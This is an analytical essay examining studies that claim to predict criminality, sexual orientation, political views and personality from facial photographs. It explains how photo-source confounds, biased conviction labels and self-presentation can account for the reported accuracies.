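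The choice of photograph can suggest a person's class. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed whether strangers were rich or poor. They were correct about 57 per cent of the time with pictures from dating websites, but only 51.5 per cent of the time with pictures taken under standard conditions. Standardising the photographs removed almost four-fifths of their advantage over chance. The study tested people, but a program trained on the dating pictures would have had the same clues.

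Wu and Zhang answered the objection about cameras by pointing to their tests with random speckle added to the photographs. The network was still 76.9 per cent accurate at the higher noise level. They argued that the noise would overpower any camera signature, so the remaining accuracy had to come from the faces.

Experiments by Liu and He show why this does not follow. Liu and He also added noise to their images, and accuracy at naming the collection each image came from fell from 84.7 per cent to 77.3, then to 75.1 with more noise. Accuracy stayed at 78 per cent or higher when they blurred the images or shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. The noise levels are not directly comparable with Wu and Zhang's, but Liu and He's network had been trained only to recognise sources, and it still did so after the fine detail was damaged, so it must have been using larger features. In portraits, such features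 could include expression, the tilt of the head and the distance from the lens. Adding noise does not remove any of these.

### Why shuffled labels do not rule out the source

Wu and Zhang's main defence was that their programs could not have overfitted, because they did no better than chance on random labels. Calling Bullshit replied that overfitting was not its objection. The case study suggested that the programs had learned a real difference between the two sets of photographs, which Wu and Zhang had misinterpreted.

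A program that only recognised a picture's source would also fail this test. If it could perfectly distinguish Wu and Zhang's 730 police and wanted-notice pictures from their 1,126 web pictures, it would be right every time with the original labels. Random labelling would mark about half of each group as "criminal", or about 365 of the first and 563 of the second. The source would no longer predict the label, so accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent.

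Liu and He made almost the same comparison. They randomly divided one collection into three artificial "datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough images, the network memorised every training example, but it scored only about 33 per cent on new ones, which is chance, compared with 84.7 per cent for three real collections. Wu and Zhang also found high accuracy with real labels and chance accuracy with random ones, but that pattern would appear whether their program detected criminals or police photographs.

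Shuffling labels within groups can measure the effect of a confounder. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes this method for medical studies, where most patients might be men and most healthy volunteers women. The researcher shuffles the labels among the men and separately among the women. Men still have the label "patient" more often, so a program that detects only sex will still do better than chance. Its score on the shuffled labels shows how well sex alone predicts them.

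In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the data contained a confounder but no sign of the disease. The classifier had an AUC of about 0.75, but it did just as well on labels shuffled within the groups. In another simulation, the data contained both the confounder and signs of the disease. The AUC was 0.98 with the real labels and about 0.9 with the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as the confounder.

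For covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, he proves that subtraction gives the exact answer:

covariance with the confounder held constant = total covariance − average covariance after shuffling within groups

In Wu and Zhang's data, the relevant groups are the sources. Every photograph from a police source is labelled "criminal" and every web photograph "non-criminal", so shuffling the labels within a source changes nothing. The two terms on the right are therefore equal, and the result is zero for every feature of the face. The network would also still score 89.5 per cent after the shuffle.

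The zero means that adjusting for the source cannot separate its effect from the effect of the face, because no source includes both kinds of men. A larger sample with the same design would have the same problem. The zero does not mean that faces contain no information about convictions. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that claims to predict a label from images if the images for each label come from different sources.

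### Checks that would separate the explanations

The easiest check is to hide the face and see whether the classifier still works. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment on Yale Faces B, a collection of photographs used to test face recognition. Researchers cut a 20 by 20 pixel square of blank background from the top left corner of every picture and trained a network to name the person in the original photograph. The network was right about 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.57 per cent for guessing. It may have relied on small differences in lighting or camera settings between sittings.

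Wu and Zhang could do the same with the backgrounds they removed. If the corners of the uncropped portraits predicted the label almost as well as the faces did, a classifier could come close to the published accuracy without using the face. A score near chance would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because it would suggest that the backgrounds contained no useful traces but would not rule out a difference in smiles.

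When no background is available, Erukude and colleagues propose altering the whole picture in ways that affect its visible content and its hidden traces differently. The Fourier transform, one of their methods, represents the picture as a combination of wave patterns. Comparing a classifier's accuracy before and after these changes can show whether the classifier depends on something other than the visible subject.

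Researchers can also test a single cue by itself. Programs that judge whether two people are related once did well on a collection of family photographs whose creators had cropped each related pair from the same picture. According to Bowyer and colleagues, another team compared only the colours of the two images, without analysing the faces, and did better than several published programs. An equivalent test for criminality would use a classifier given only measures of compression, blur or noise.

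A second kind of check uses photographs from a source that the program has never seen, as Bowyer and colleagues did with FERET. This check can mislead if the new photographs share the old differences between groups. A program trained on Chinese police pictures and company portraits, for example, might also separate Brazilian police pictures from company portraits, because people smile for company websites in both countries. A better test would reverse the usual pairing, using company portraits of people who have convictions and police identity photographs of people who do not. A program that recognised sources would then get most of the labels wrong. One that detected something about the people should still do better than chance, though probably less well than before, since classifiers often lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures.

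The most convincing design would photograph both groups in the same way. Bowyer and colleagues suggest cropping two similar people, one with a criminal record and one without, from the same group photograph, such as a team picture. They also suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a record. The twins would share their ancestry and usually much of their upbringing, but they would make a poor test of Lombroso's theory that inborn facial structure reveals a criminal. Both twins would have the same inborn structure, so a classifier should fail to tell them apart even if he was right.

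Bowyer and colleagues recommend that any study keep its test photographs secret and limit the number of attempts, so that researchers cannot keep adjusting a program until it happens to do well. A government could come close to the ideal study if it photographed everyone for identity documents on the same equipment, before any arrests, and matched the photographs to court records years later. This would remove most differences between the photographs, but the people in them would still differ in income, and the labels would still depend on whom the police arrested and the courts convicted.

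## What the label "criminal" records

Even if researchers photographed everyone on the same equipment, someone would still have to decide whose pictures to label "criminal". Researchers nearly always leave that decision to the police or the courts. An act enters the official record only after several people have made choices, and each choice depends partly on things other than what the offender did.

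### From an offence to a photograph

First, someone has to notice the offence and report it. Burglary victims have a reason to call the police if their insurer asks for a crime number. Victims of a violent partner may be too frightened to call, and a company may prefer to dismiss an embezzler quietly. The police then have to suspect the right person, which is easier if he lives where they patrol, they already have him on file, or a witness picks him out. After an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect, and the verdict depends partly on the surviving evidence and the defendant's lawyer. Finally, someone has to release a photograph. Police forces publish wanted notices for people they can't find, so a collection of these notices overrepresents fugitives.

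The people in the research datasets had reached different stages of the criminal justice process. Wu and Zhang's 330 wanted men were suspects, and the people in Hashemi and Hall's mugshots had been arrested. The Illinois prisoners in the study by Alshahrani and colleagues had been convicted and sentenced to prison, so that dataset leaves out offenders whom the courts only fined. All these researchers called the people in their photographs criminals. Bowyer and colleagues searched the mugshot collection's documentation file for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. They also point out that Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. have mugshots, because the police arrested them for peaceful protest.

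A conviction is better evidence than an arrest, but about 95 per cent of American convictions follow a plea deal, not a trial. Bowyer and colleagues cite figures showing that 15 per cent of exonerees had pleaded guilty, rising to 49 per cent in manslaughter cases and 66 per cent in drug cases. These figures show that a guilty plea can be false, though nobody knows how many guilty pleas come from innocent people. The "non-criminal" group may in turn include people who have broken the law, since researchers can't check that everyone in it never has.

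### One face with several labels

Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of the same person. The first shows him before he has thought of committing a crime, the second after he has decided to commit one, and the third after he has committed it but before he is caught. He is in prison in the fourth and free again in the fifth. A developer who labels only the last two "criminal" has to believe that a conviction changes the face. Labelling the last three implies that the act changes it, and labelling all five implies that he was born to offend.

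Their conclusion that no general program could work is too strong, because a trait can predict offending without causing it or determining anyone's fate. Men commit more violence than women, so even the first photograph would give a little information about risk by showing the person's sex. A defender of face classifiers could claim that other features have a similar statistical link to offending. But that link would have to be the same in all five photographs, and the conviction appears only partway through the series. The defender would therefore need a label that describes the person's whole life.

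Thomas Doswell, whose photograph Bowyer and colleagues use to illustrate the idea, spent 19 years in jail for a crime he did not commit, until DNA evidence freed him. A researcher using court records would have labelled him a non-criminal before his conviction, a criminal for the next 19 years and a non-criminal after his exoneration. Although he was innocent of the crime throughout, his label would have depended on when the researcher collected the data.

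Changes in the law also change labels. American states made marital rape a crime between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but many states have decriminalised it. Two people who did the same thing can therefore have different labels depending on where or when they did it.

### How appearance affects suspicion and guilt

If looks influence any of the steps towards a conviction, faces will correlate with convictions even if they have no connection with offending. People largely agree about who looks criminal. In *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions of Criminality?*, Flowe (2012) had people rate police mugshots and carefully controlled portraits. In both sets, the faces that looked more criminal also looked less trustworthy and more dominant. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) note that psychologists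 established early on that people share such impressions. A prejudice shared by witnesses, police officers and jurors pushes decisions in the same direction each time, so it does not cancel out over many cases as individual quirks would tend to.

Eyewitness identification is one way a person's looks could lead to a wrongful conviction. An American lineup usually has six people, one suspect and five others whom the police know to be innocent. If the offender is absent, witnesses tend to choose someone anyway, and an innocent suspect who stands out is at risk of being misidentified. Clevinger (2020), in *An Investigation of Criminal Face Bias in the Innocence Project Cases*, counts 356 people exonerated by DNA evidence, 246 of them in cases involving eyewitness identification.

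Clevinger combined mugshots of 64 men, 37 exonerated and 27 confirmed guilty by DNA, with 64 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. She asked 214 Black women students to rate how criminal the men looked on a seven-point scale. The guilty men scored about 1.0 point higher than the men from the database, and the exonerated men about 0.9 higher. The difference between the guilty and the exonerated was not statistically significant.

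The gap between the mugshots and the database portraits is hard to interpret because the photos were taken under different conditions. Comparing guilty and exonerated men is fairer, since both groups had mugshots, and it suggests that looking criminal does not distinguish the guilty from the wrongly convicted. However, a witness is most likely to misidentify an innocent man who resembles the offender, which would make the two groups look alike even if criminals did have distinctive faces.

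Not every suspected bias has appeared in experiments. In a study reported by Lab Manager, participants did not remember a man as more threatening after learning that he was an alleged violent criminal, although the researchers had expected them to.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Out of the Picture* (Chen, Fine and colleagues, 2021), which studied 95 boys aged 13 to 17 whom the police had arrested for the first time, for minor offences such as vandalism and theft. Officials could send each boy to the juvenile court or deal with him informally, for example through community service. Twenty-four students who knew nothing about the boys rated their photographs for qualities such as meanness and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for how negative an impression each face made.

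A boy whose score was one standard deviation higher had 2.64 times the odds of going to court. If his chance would otherwise have been 50 per cent, it would rise to 73 per cent, with a wide margin of error (56 to 85 per cent). Boys with darker skin were also more likely to go to court, even after the researchers adjusted for ethnicity. Whether the offence was violent made no detectable difference.

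This design has two advantages over most research on appearance and justice. The justice system photographed the boys at intake against the same background, and none of them had a previous arrest that could explain harsher treatment. But the sample was small, and Chen and colleagues could not fully explain why more attractive boys were also more likely to go to court. Attractive faces generally made a less negative impression, yet attractiveness and a negative impression each raised the odds of going to court when the researchers adjusted for the other. A few more cases can change such estimates a great deal, so a larger study needs to confirm the figure of 2.64.

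Experiments on guilt can rule out differences in conduct by using imaginary crimes. Ford, Penton-Voak and Pound (2020), in *Justice is (not so) blind*, showed participants twelve short police announcements, each with a picture of the man charged. They made the faces by blending photographs of real men, then altered each one to look more or less agreeable and more or less masculine. Each participant saw one version of each face, chosen at random, and decided whether the man was guilty. The main analysis covered 4,428 judgements by 369 people.

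| Imaginary crime | Judged guilty, agreeable face | Judged guilty, disagreeable face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 45% | 69% | 24 points |
| Burglary | 53% | 61% | 8 points |
| Rape | 52% | 67% | 15 points |

The percentages average the masculine and feminine versions of the faces, because masculinity had no significant effect on the verdicts. A feature that people associate with toughness therefore does not necessarily make a man look guilty, although Ford and colleagues did not test the facial width-to-height ratio.

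The experiment probably overstates how much looks affect a trial. The announcements contained no evidence, so participants had almost nothing but the face to judge by. Ford and colleagues also excluded 26 people who always answered "not guilty", the right answer for anyone who presumes innocence, and 21 who always answered "guilty". The face made no difference to these 47 people, so including them would reduce the effect for assault from about 24 points to 21.

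The effect may disappear when participants have more to consider. In one experiment in *Effects of Male Defendants' Attractiveness and Trustworthiness on Simulated Judicial Decisions*, neither how attractive nor how trustworthy a man looked significantly affected whether people convicted him of a swindle. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the margin of error allowed for a fivefold difference in the odds of conviction between trustworthy and untrustworthy faces.

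Evidence about what happens in jury rooms is mostly anecdotal. In *Can You "See" Criminal Intent?* (2026), a column carried by QOSHE, a career prosecutor recalls decades of hearing prospective jurors say, "He looks guilty."

### Death sentences and facial trustworthiness

The psychologists John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule collected photographs of 742 convicted murderers in Florida, some sentenced to death and others to life in prison. Volunteers rated how trustworthy the men looked. Each volunteer saw about 100 faces and was told nothing about the men, according to an interview with Rule in the University of Toronto's *Professor Nicholas Rule of U of T's Social Perception & Cognition Lab*. *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (2015) reported that men who looked less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death.

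One possible explanation was that the worst murderers really do look less trustworthy. To test this, Wilson and Rule repeated the exercise with 37 men who had been sentenced to death or life in prison and later exonerated. Pacific Standard's *Another Reason to Oppose the Death Penalty* reports that 39 people rated the faces. The men who had been sentenced to death again looked less trustworthy, even though they were innocent and had no crimes for their faces to reveal. Wilson and Rule concluded that the effect was a bias that could mislead people "independent of any potential kernels of truth", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*.

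The reasoning is good, but 37 is a small sample and the photographs were taken after sentencing. Ford and colleagues suggest a "Dorian Grey effect", in which a man's experiences might have changed his face. A death sentence could itself have caused a grim expression, because the man was waiting for execution.

In a follow-up, Wilson and Rule found the same pattern in a new set of murderers. They also showed people the faces of men who were not criminals, described the men as murderers and asked for hypothetical sentences. How trustworthy a man looked affected the sentence people chose. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to replicate the original finding in three ways: with the original photographs, with several photographs of each man, and with a larger sample of men. They found little support in any of the three studies for a link between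 trustworthiness and sentence, and the choice of photograph significantly affected how people judged a man.

The failed replication with the original photographs is the most damaging, since a real effect should have appeared again when new people rated the same faces. The positive results all come from one pair of researchers, so it remains doubtful whether looks influence real death sentences. Even if they do, a bias that affects only the sentence would not change the label, because a man on death row and a man serving life are both "criminals" in a training set.

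### How well people recognise convicts

Wu and Zhang cited 2011 research by Jeffrey Valla and his colleagues at Cornell, in which people distinguished criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, the distance in standard deviations between observers' average impressions of the two groups, where 0 means that observers can't tell the groups apart. Valla's observers had a d′ of 0.5, according to *Who's That girl?* by Sučić, Wertag and colleagues. An observer with that score would pick the criminal about 64 per cent of the time when shown one person from each group. Valla's observers matched faces to specific crimes with only 10 to 20 per cent accuracy.

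Valla's photographs of criminals were mugshots, and his photographs of non-criminals were of students on campus, so his observers could have used the same kinds of clues as a program that recognises where a photograph came from. Another team compared people from America's Most Wanted with winners of the Nobel Peace Prize.

Sučić and colleagues tried to make the photographs more similar by matching age and picture quality and excluding mugshots. They used ten women from Interpol's list of wanted suspects and ten of their own friends and acquaintances. The 832 participants called 45 per cent of the wanted women and 30 per cent of the others criminal, and were right 57 per cent of the time overall. Their d′ was 0.36, equivalent to picking the wanted woman from a pair about 60 per cent of the time.

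They concluded that people did not do significantly better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, because 832 people guessing at random would almost never average 57 per cent. A better reason for caution is that there were only ten wanted women, and their photographs again came from a different source. A few unrepresentative photographs could have produced the whole advantage over chance.

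Rule, Krendl and Ambady first showed that the type of photograph affects how trustworthy someone looks. They then compared people from similar backgrounds and found no difference in apparent trustworthiness between corporate criminals and other executives, or between military criminals and military heroes. In another experiment, they tempted students to cheat on a test, and the students' faces did not reveal who cheated. Cheating is a minor offence, but the researchers knew what each student had done without relying on a court's verdict.

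Bowyer and colleagues describe a later study, from Cornell in 2018, in which all the photographs came from the same source and people still identified the convicted slightly more often than chance. Using a single source makes this result more persuasive than Valla's, but it could mean either that offenders look different or that looks affect who gets convicted.

### A correlation with no difference in conduct

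To see how the second explanation would work, imagine 100,000 men with wide faces and 100,000 with narrow ones. In each group, 5 per cent, or 5,000 men, commit an offence. Suppose that witnesses, police and jurors find wide faces more suspicious, and that courts convict 24 per cent of the wide-faced offenders, 16 per cent of the narrow-faced offenders and no innocent men.

| | Wide faces | Narrow faces |
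|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Offenders | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Convicted offenders | 1,200 | 800 |
| Unconvicted offenders | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| All unconvicted men | 98,800 | 99,200 |

Of the 2,000 convicted men, 60 per cent have wide faces. Suppose a researcher builds a test set of 1,000 convicted and 1,000 unconvicted men, all photographed with the same camera. The rule "wide means criminal" correctly labels about 600 of the convicted men and 501 of the unconvicted men, 50.1 per cent of whom have narrow faces, so its accuracy is about 55 per cent. This result would hold up in new samples, and a larger study would make it more certain. But if the test set had 1,000 offenders and 1,000 men who had never offended, the rule would be right 50 per cent of the time.

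In this example, courts convict wide-faced offenders 1.5 times as often as narrow-faced ones. A small bias at each step could produce that difference. If wide-faced offenders were 11 per cent more likely to pass through each of four steps, such as suspicion, arrest, charge and verdict, the combined ratio would be 1.11⁴, or about 1.5.

Biased convictions are unlikely to explain most of Wu and Zhang's 89.5 per cent accuracy. Even if courts in the example convicted only wide-faced men, the rule would label all the convicted men correctly but only about half of the others, for an accuracy of about 75 per cent. For the rule to reach 90 per cent, only about one man in five could have the suspicious look, and courts would have to convict nobody else. Differences between the photographs could produce that accuracy much more easily. Prejudice in the justice system is a better explanation for the small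 advantage that might remain after researchers have removed those differences.

### When the program guides suspicion

Suppose the police in the example start using the rule, dividing their attention between wide-faced and narrow-faced men according to each group's share of the latest convictions. Wide-faced men made up 60 per cent of the convicted, so they now get 60 per cent of the attention, 1.5 times as much as narrow-faced men. Witnesses and jurors are as biased as before, so the same amount of attention is also 1.5 times as likely to lead to a conviction if the offender has a wide face. The ratio of wide-faced to narrow-faced convictions therefore rises from 1.5 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), and it grows by the same factor each time the police update their records. The table assumes that courts convict 2,000 men in every round.

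| Round | Wide-faced offenders convicted | Narrow-faced offenders convicted | Wide-faced share of the convicted | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the police use the rule | 24% | 16% | 60% | 55% |
| First | 28% | 12% | 69% | 60% |
| Second | 31% | 9% | 77% | 64% |
| Third | 33% | 7% | 84% | 67% |

The rate of offending is still 5 per cent in both groups. The police would see the rule become more accurate and might take this as proof that it works, but the improvement comes from their own change in behaviour. Meanwhile, more narrow-faced offenders escape. If witnesses and jurors lost their prejudice at the start, the ratio would stay at 1.5 indefinitely, because police attention would keep reproducing the old imbalance.

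A second kind of feedback could change people's behavior. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that boys who went through the juvenile justice system were more likely to offend later. Some of that difference surely existed beforehand, since officials may send the boys they worry about most to court. But if going to court makes some boys more likely to offend, and officials send boys there partly because of their faces, a link between looks and crime could develop where none existed.

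Wu and Zhang called their own reliance on convictions "a serious oversight" but did not accept that the problem was insoluble. They argued that feedback can be negative as well as positive, so programs could help detect and correct human prejudice. They also suggested that well-trained experts could try to keep the accused person's appearance from influencing legal decisions, and that statistical methods could deal with errors in the labels, including systematic ones.

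Chen and colleagues recommend that officials read the details of a case before they see the young person's name, race or photograph. Experts could review old verdicts in the same way. This would help with decisions that officials make from a file, but it could not identify offenders who never had one, including the 8,000 of 10,000 offenders in the worked example who are in the unconvicted group.

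Correcting the bias statistically is similarly difficult, because a researcher would need to know that courts convict 24 per cent of one group of offenders and 16 per cent of the other. Conviction records contain only the 1,200 and 800 convictions. Those numbers would be the same if courts convicted 20 per cent of offenders in both groups and wide-faced men offended 1.5 times as often. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about offending from outside the justice system, such as confidential surveys, which have their own errors. Wu and Zhang are right that a program trained on unbiased labels would not learn the courts' prejudices, but in this example it would also find no link between face width and offending.

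## The case that faces carry real information about people

A face carries some information about its owner, even though the criminality studies were faulty. Anyone can see a stranger's approximate age and usually their sex, and both are related to how likely people are to break the law. The disputed claim is that a face also reveals psychological traits, beyond what age, sex and ethnicity would suggest. The best-known case for it comes from Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist whose large study found no substantial link between personality and the facial width-to-height ratio. His studies avoid the worst fault in Wu and Zhang's design, because the people being compared posted their pictures on the same websites or sat for the same camera. The labels also came mainly from the people pictured rather than the police.

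### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Kosinski published a study of 35,326 photographs from an American dating website. Everyone in the sample was white and identified as gay or straight. They converted each face into a list of numbers, using a network that other researchers had trained to recognise the same person in different photographs, then fitted a statistical model to find which numbers differed between gay and straight people.

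Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81 per cent of the time. In the same test with women, it was right 71 per cent of the time. With five photographs of each person, its accuracy rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Human judges were less accurate, at 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

These percentages describe choices between two people, an easier task than finding gay people in a crowd. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang work out what the 91 per cent would mean for 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. The other 53 would be straight men misclassified as gay.

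Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, suggested that the classifier had detected grooming. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore less eyeshadow than straight women, and gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee. Guesses based on eyeshadow alone correctly identified the lesbian in a pair of women 63 per cent of the time. Adding six questions about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised that to 70 per cent, almost the same as the classifier's 71.

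Grooming could therefore explain the result for women. The survey does not prove that it did, because predictions from a questionnaire and from photographs can score the same for different reasons. The essay also gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' second explanation was camera angle. In the composite picture of straight men, the nostrils are more visible and the eyebrows flatter, as they would be if the men had held the camera low. A low camera also makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Wang and Kosinski had interpreted those proportions as masculine bone structure, but it is hard to tell from a flat picture whether they come from bone structure or camera angle.

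Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, checked several of these explanations with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. He found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, which is evidence against the camera-angle explanation, at least for his photographs. Andrews and colleagues, however, later called angle and head tilt the most powerful signal in the original study. Leuner's classifiers still worked when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. He also blurred the pictures so heavily that little remained except the main colours of the face and its immediate background. A classifier trained on these did about as well as one trained on the positions of facial features.

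| Basis of the judgement | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, Wang and Kosinski | 61% | 54% |
| Network with one photograph, Wang and Kosinski | 81% | 71% |
| Outline of the face only, Wang and Kosinski | 75% | 63% |
| Network, Leuner | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features, Leuner | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred picture, Leuner | 63% | 72% |

Wang and Kosinski's network was more accurate for men, while Leuner's was more accurate for women. If they had measured the same fixed difference in faces, both would probably have been more accurate for the same group. The reversal suggests that much of the signal depends on who uses each website and how they present themselves there.

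Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, found a similar result by covering the face. A classifier still did significantly better than chance when only a thin border of background remained. Another classifier, given only the average brightness of each of the picture's three colours, also did significantly better than chance. Gay men had uploaded brighter photographs than straight men.

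Kosinski and Wang list both of these studies as successful replications. The studies do support the claim that dating photographs expose sexual orientation, but they weaken the further claim that fixed facial features expose it. Kosinski and Wang's best evidence for the further claim is the accuracy they got from the outline of the face. However, body weight and distance to the camera can also change that outline.

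Wang and Kosinski wrote in a preprint that their results gave "strong support" to the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to male hormones before birth, which would also shape the face. In the published version, they called the results "consistent with" the theory. Andrews and colleagues rightly object that a classifier's accuracy cannot identify a biological mechanism. They also call it circular to report that gay men's faces were more feminine, because any dividing line between gay and straight faces would produce that result. This objection is too strong, since the two groups could have differed in ways unrelated to femininity. A better objection is that the femininity scores came from another network analysing photographs of the same kind, so they could reflect make-up and beards as well as bone structure.

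In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticised the whole approach for taking a social phenomenon out of its context. According to Leuner, they also thought two categories were too few and wanted classifiers to have a third for uncertain results.

### Political views in profile pictures

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied the same approach to 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had stated their political views on a dating website or on Facebook. In the largest group, 862,770 Americans from the dating website, the classifier told a liberal from a conservative in 72 per cent of pairs. People typically manage about 55 per cent. Among the Facebook users, the classifier was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66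 per cent for a 100-question personality questionnaire.

Older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative in America, so part of this accuracy came from obvious demographic clues. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell to between 65 and 71 per cent, depending on the sample. He also tested each model on the other samples. The one trained on American dating photographs scored 71 per cent on Facebook pictures and 67 per cent on British dating photographs. The criminality researchers never showed that their programs worked on photographs from a different source.

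The task was easier than judging the general public, because Kosinski left out about half of the dating website's users, who had called themselves centrists, chosen another label or said they did not know. Users had also chosen their own pictures. Head angle alone predicted political orientation correctly 58 per cent of the time, and facial expression 57 per cent. All the visible features he measured reached only 59 per cent together, but he conceded that better measurements of such features might explain the whole result. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen objected in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* that nobody had yet mapped which parts of the pictures such a program relied on, so nobody had even confirmed that the face was relevant.

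### Expressionless portraits

The best answer to these objections was to take new photographs under controlled conditions. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) photographed 591 people at a private American university. The participants removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair, tied back their hair and wore identical black T-shirts. They sat at a fixed distance from the camera and relaxed their faces while breathing out.

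A face-recognition network turned each face into 256 numbers. A statistical model trained on the other participants' faces and answers then used those numbers to predict each person's score on a five-question political scale. The predictions had a correlation of 0.22 (margin of error 0.15 to 0.30) with the scores after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity. The face therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in political views, and the prediction errors were 2.4 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average for everyone.

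Kosinski and colleagues convert the result of the earlier study of profile pictures to a correlation of 0.38. They attribute the drop to 0.22 in their own study partly to the much smaller sample and partly to their controls. They compare 0.22 with the correlation between job interviews and later job performance, about 0.20. The comparison of size is fair, but it could equally be used to argue against relying on interviews.

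They also report that human raters did about as well as the network, with a correlation of 0.21. This claim is much weaker, because the figure was the highest of 15 results and comes from averaging 11 ratings of each face, which was possible for only 145 of the photographs. The correlation was 0.02 with a single rating, 0.10 with eight, and 0.02 with 13, when only 59 photographs were left.

The network's result has better support. Kosinski and colleagues applied a model trained on the white participants to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, most of them smiling. Its predictions correlated with party at only 0.13, but the correlation was positive in all three countries, among men and women, and among Black and white politicians. A model that had learned only some peculiarity of the laboratory would probably have failed this test.

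It is less certain what the model detected. In the average portraits, liberals had smaller chins, and their lips and noses were lower in the picture. Andrews and colleagues point out that a face looks like this when the head tilts forward. Participants were told to hold the chin at a right angle to the body, but people are poor judges of such angles. Andrews and colleagues recommend a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

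Kosinski and colleagues acknowledged that head position might have played some role but thought it unlikely to be substantial. They checked that both ears looked the same size and averaged each portrait with its mirror image. These precautions dealt better with heads turned sideways than with heads tilted forward, because a lowered chin is equally low in the mirror image. The politicians' official portraits do not resolve the matter either, since liberals and conservatives might hold their heads differently in those too. Three-dimensional scans, which the researchers suggest, would separate the size of a chin from its angle.

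Even if tilt explained everything, the portraits would still contain information about the participants, but it would be a habit of posture that goes with their politics rather than a difference in facial structure. Kosinski and colleagues argue that a structural difference is likely anyway, because one could arise in so many ways. Looks affect how others treat a person, habits such as drinking and smiling leave traces on the face, and genes influence both faces and political views. These are good reasons to look for a link, but they do not show how large it is. Two traits can also both be strongly inherited without sharing any genes.

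### Whether to publish a warning

Kosinski presents these studies as warnings. He told Simmons (2021) in an interview that start-ups had filed patents for reading traits from faces as early as 2008. He and Wang showed their results on sexual orientation to policymakers and gay-rights groups, and waited two or three years before publishing. In his view, hiding the risk protects nobody, because companies with a financial interest will discover it anyway. The risk is serious because some countries punish homosexuality with death.

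According to Leuner, Todorov replied that merely discussing the possibility might encourage repressive governments to try the technique, whether or not it works. That effect is hard to measure. Kosinski and Wang used only existing tools and standard methods, which limits how much their study could have helped a government, but it may still have given the idea publicity and respectability.

Their warning holds even if the signal does not come from bone structure. If eyeshadow and lighting reveal that a woman is a lesbian, her privacy is still at risk. But the source of the signal affects which photographs put people at risk. People choose their profile pictures to make an impression, and have much less control over a passport photograph or a surveillance camera. If most of the signal comes from self-presentation, accuracy should be lower for passport and surveillance images, as it was for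 the expressionless portraits.

Kosinski has described his findings in different ways. He told Simmons that "we're not really talking about faces here" but about facial images, which include style and picture quality. In *Author Note*, however, he and Wang write that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that a face displays character to some extent. Strong evidence supports the claim about images, but the claim about faces depends largely on the laboratory study, which found a weak link that head tilt might partly explain.

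### The Photo Big 5 and business careers

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used LinkedIn photographs to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,000 MBA graduates. These estimates, which they call the Photo Big 5, predicted graduates' pay, seniority, business school rank, choice of industry and moves between jobs.

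In the 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues report that the scores had about as much predictive power as race, attractiveness or educational background. The scores correlated only weakly with test results, so they added information missing from measures of ability.

It is less clear whether the scores added information about personality. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, they came from an algorithm that Kachur and colleagues published in 2020. They had trained it on volunteers' photographs and answers to an online questionnaire about themselves. The algorithm therefore predicted how people described themselves, and its predictions probably matched those descriptions only loosely. Kosinski's 2021 paper puts the accuracy of such algorithms at 64 per cent for personality, compared with 57 per cent for human judges. On his AUC scale,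 64 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so the face would account for about 6 per cent of the variance in people's answers.

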